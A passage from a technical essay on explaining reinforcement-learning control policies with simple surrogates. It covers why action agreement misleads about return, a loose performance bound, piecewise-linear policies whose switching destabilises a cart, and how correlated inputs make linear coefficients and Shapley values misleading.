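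A surrogate that chooses the same action as the original policy in most states can still perform poorly, because a few wrong actions at critical moments can matter more than many harmless differences. For one LunarLander network, *ReShap* found that a tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of the network's return, while logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. Qian and Zhao found the same pattern in the video games they tested, where a surrogate with 82.9% agreement performed poorly and one with 54.7% did better than the original.

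Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, fit a linear surrogate by giving extra weight to the choices that most affect the return. In financial trading, for example, whether to buy matters little on a quiet day but a lot when the price jumps. The method needs only recorded data, with no new queries to the network.

It rests on a lower bound for the surrogate's performance:

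surrogate's return − network's return ≥ A − γD²/(2(1 − γ)³)

A is the surrogate's average advantage over the network in the states the network visits, and is usually negative. D measures the largest difference between their action probabilities in any state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the coefficient of D² is 495,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless D is below about 0.014. Two deterministic policies that choose different actions in even one state have a D of 2.

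Even a tight bound of this kind would apply only to the return, so it could justify replacing the network with the surrogate but would not show that the network has the same symmetry or gains. Dispoto and colleagues use the bound mainly to guide training, which is a less demanding purpose.

A limit on the difference in *actions* transfers more. Suppose that the surrogate for a cart is u = −0.8x − 1.2v, and that someone has proved that the network's push is always within 0.05 of it. Then the network can hold the cart at rest only within about six centimetres of the mark, because further out the surrogate's push on a stationary cart is larger than 0.05. But the gain does not carry over. The network might compute

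u = −0.8x − 1.2v + 0.05 sin(100x)

which satisfies the limit everywhere. Its slope at the mark is +4.2 instead of −0.8, so it pushes a cart that is one centimetre to the right further to the right. Comparing the surrogate's −0.8 with a Riccati gain would say nothing about what this network does near the mark.

### A few linear policies instead of one polynomial

Wabartha and Pineau (2024) argue in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* that a linear policy is easy to read but too simple for hard tasks. As a compromise, their HyperCombinator uses a few linear pieces.

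With nine inputs, a linear policy has ten coefficients, so a piecewise-linear policy with 22 pieces has 220, as many as one full cubic. The gains are constant within each piece, unlike those of a cubic, and the piece that contains the target can be compared directly with the Riccati solution. However, a reader also needs the rule that selects the piece. If that rule is complicated, short formulas inside the pieces don't help much.

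Reading the pieces one at a time can also mislead. Consider two policies for the frictionless cart, ignoring the limit on its push:

u = −x − 0.1v and u = −4x − 0.1v

Either formula, used alone, brings the cart to rest at the mark. But if the first is used whenever the cart is moving away from the mark and the second whenever it is moving back, the cart leaves under a weak pull and returns under a strong one, so each swing carries it about 78% further than the last. Polynomials avoid this problem because they have no pieces to switch between, although a reader still has to check the closed loop.

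### Inputs that move together

The eight-feature apartment model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, although extra rooms do not make an apartment cheaper. The model also counted bedrooms and bathrooms, which are correlated with the total, and the negative weight corrected for this overlap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that participants may have taken the negative weight for a mistake.

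Control policies run into this problem whenever one input can be calculated from others. Suppose that the cart's computer stores the previous position p from a tenth of a second ago and calculates the velocity as v = 10(x − p). If the policy receives all three numbers, these formulas always give the same push:

u = −0.8x − 1.2v

u = −12.8x + 12p

u = −20.8x + 0.8v + 20p

The coefficients in the third formula are misleading. The velocity coefficient is positive, which makes the policy appear to speed up a moving cart, and the position coefficient is 26 times the one in the first formula, which makes the policy appear to respond much more strongly to position. But a coefficient describes the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, and here no input can change alone. A sparsity penalty that counts terms would rule out the third formula but would not distinguish between the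 first two.

The formulas are no longer equivalent when the machine has a fault. If a memory fault shifts the stored p by one centimetre after the computer has calculated v, the first formula is unaffected, but the push given by the third changes by 0.2. Training data from a machine without faults would never show this difference.

Shapley values do not solve the problem either. Take the policy u = −x, which ignores velocity, and suppose that in all the recorded states v = −0.5x and the average position is zero. The action can then be calculated from either x or v, so the version of Shapley values that Li and colleagues use, which accounts for such correlations, gives position and velocity half the credit each. This reasonably describes which inputs *predict* the action in the data, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that the policy brakes. On the frictionless cart, this policy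 never brings the cart to rest.
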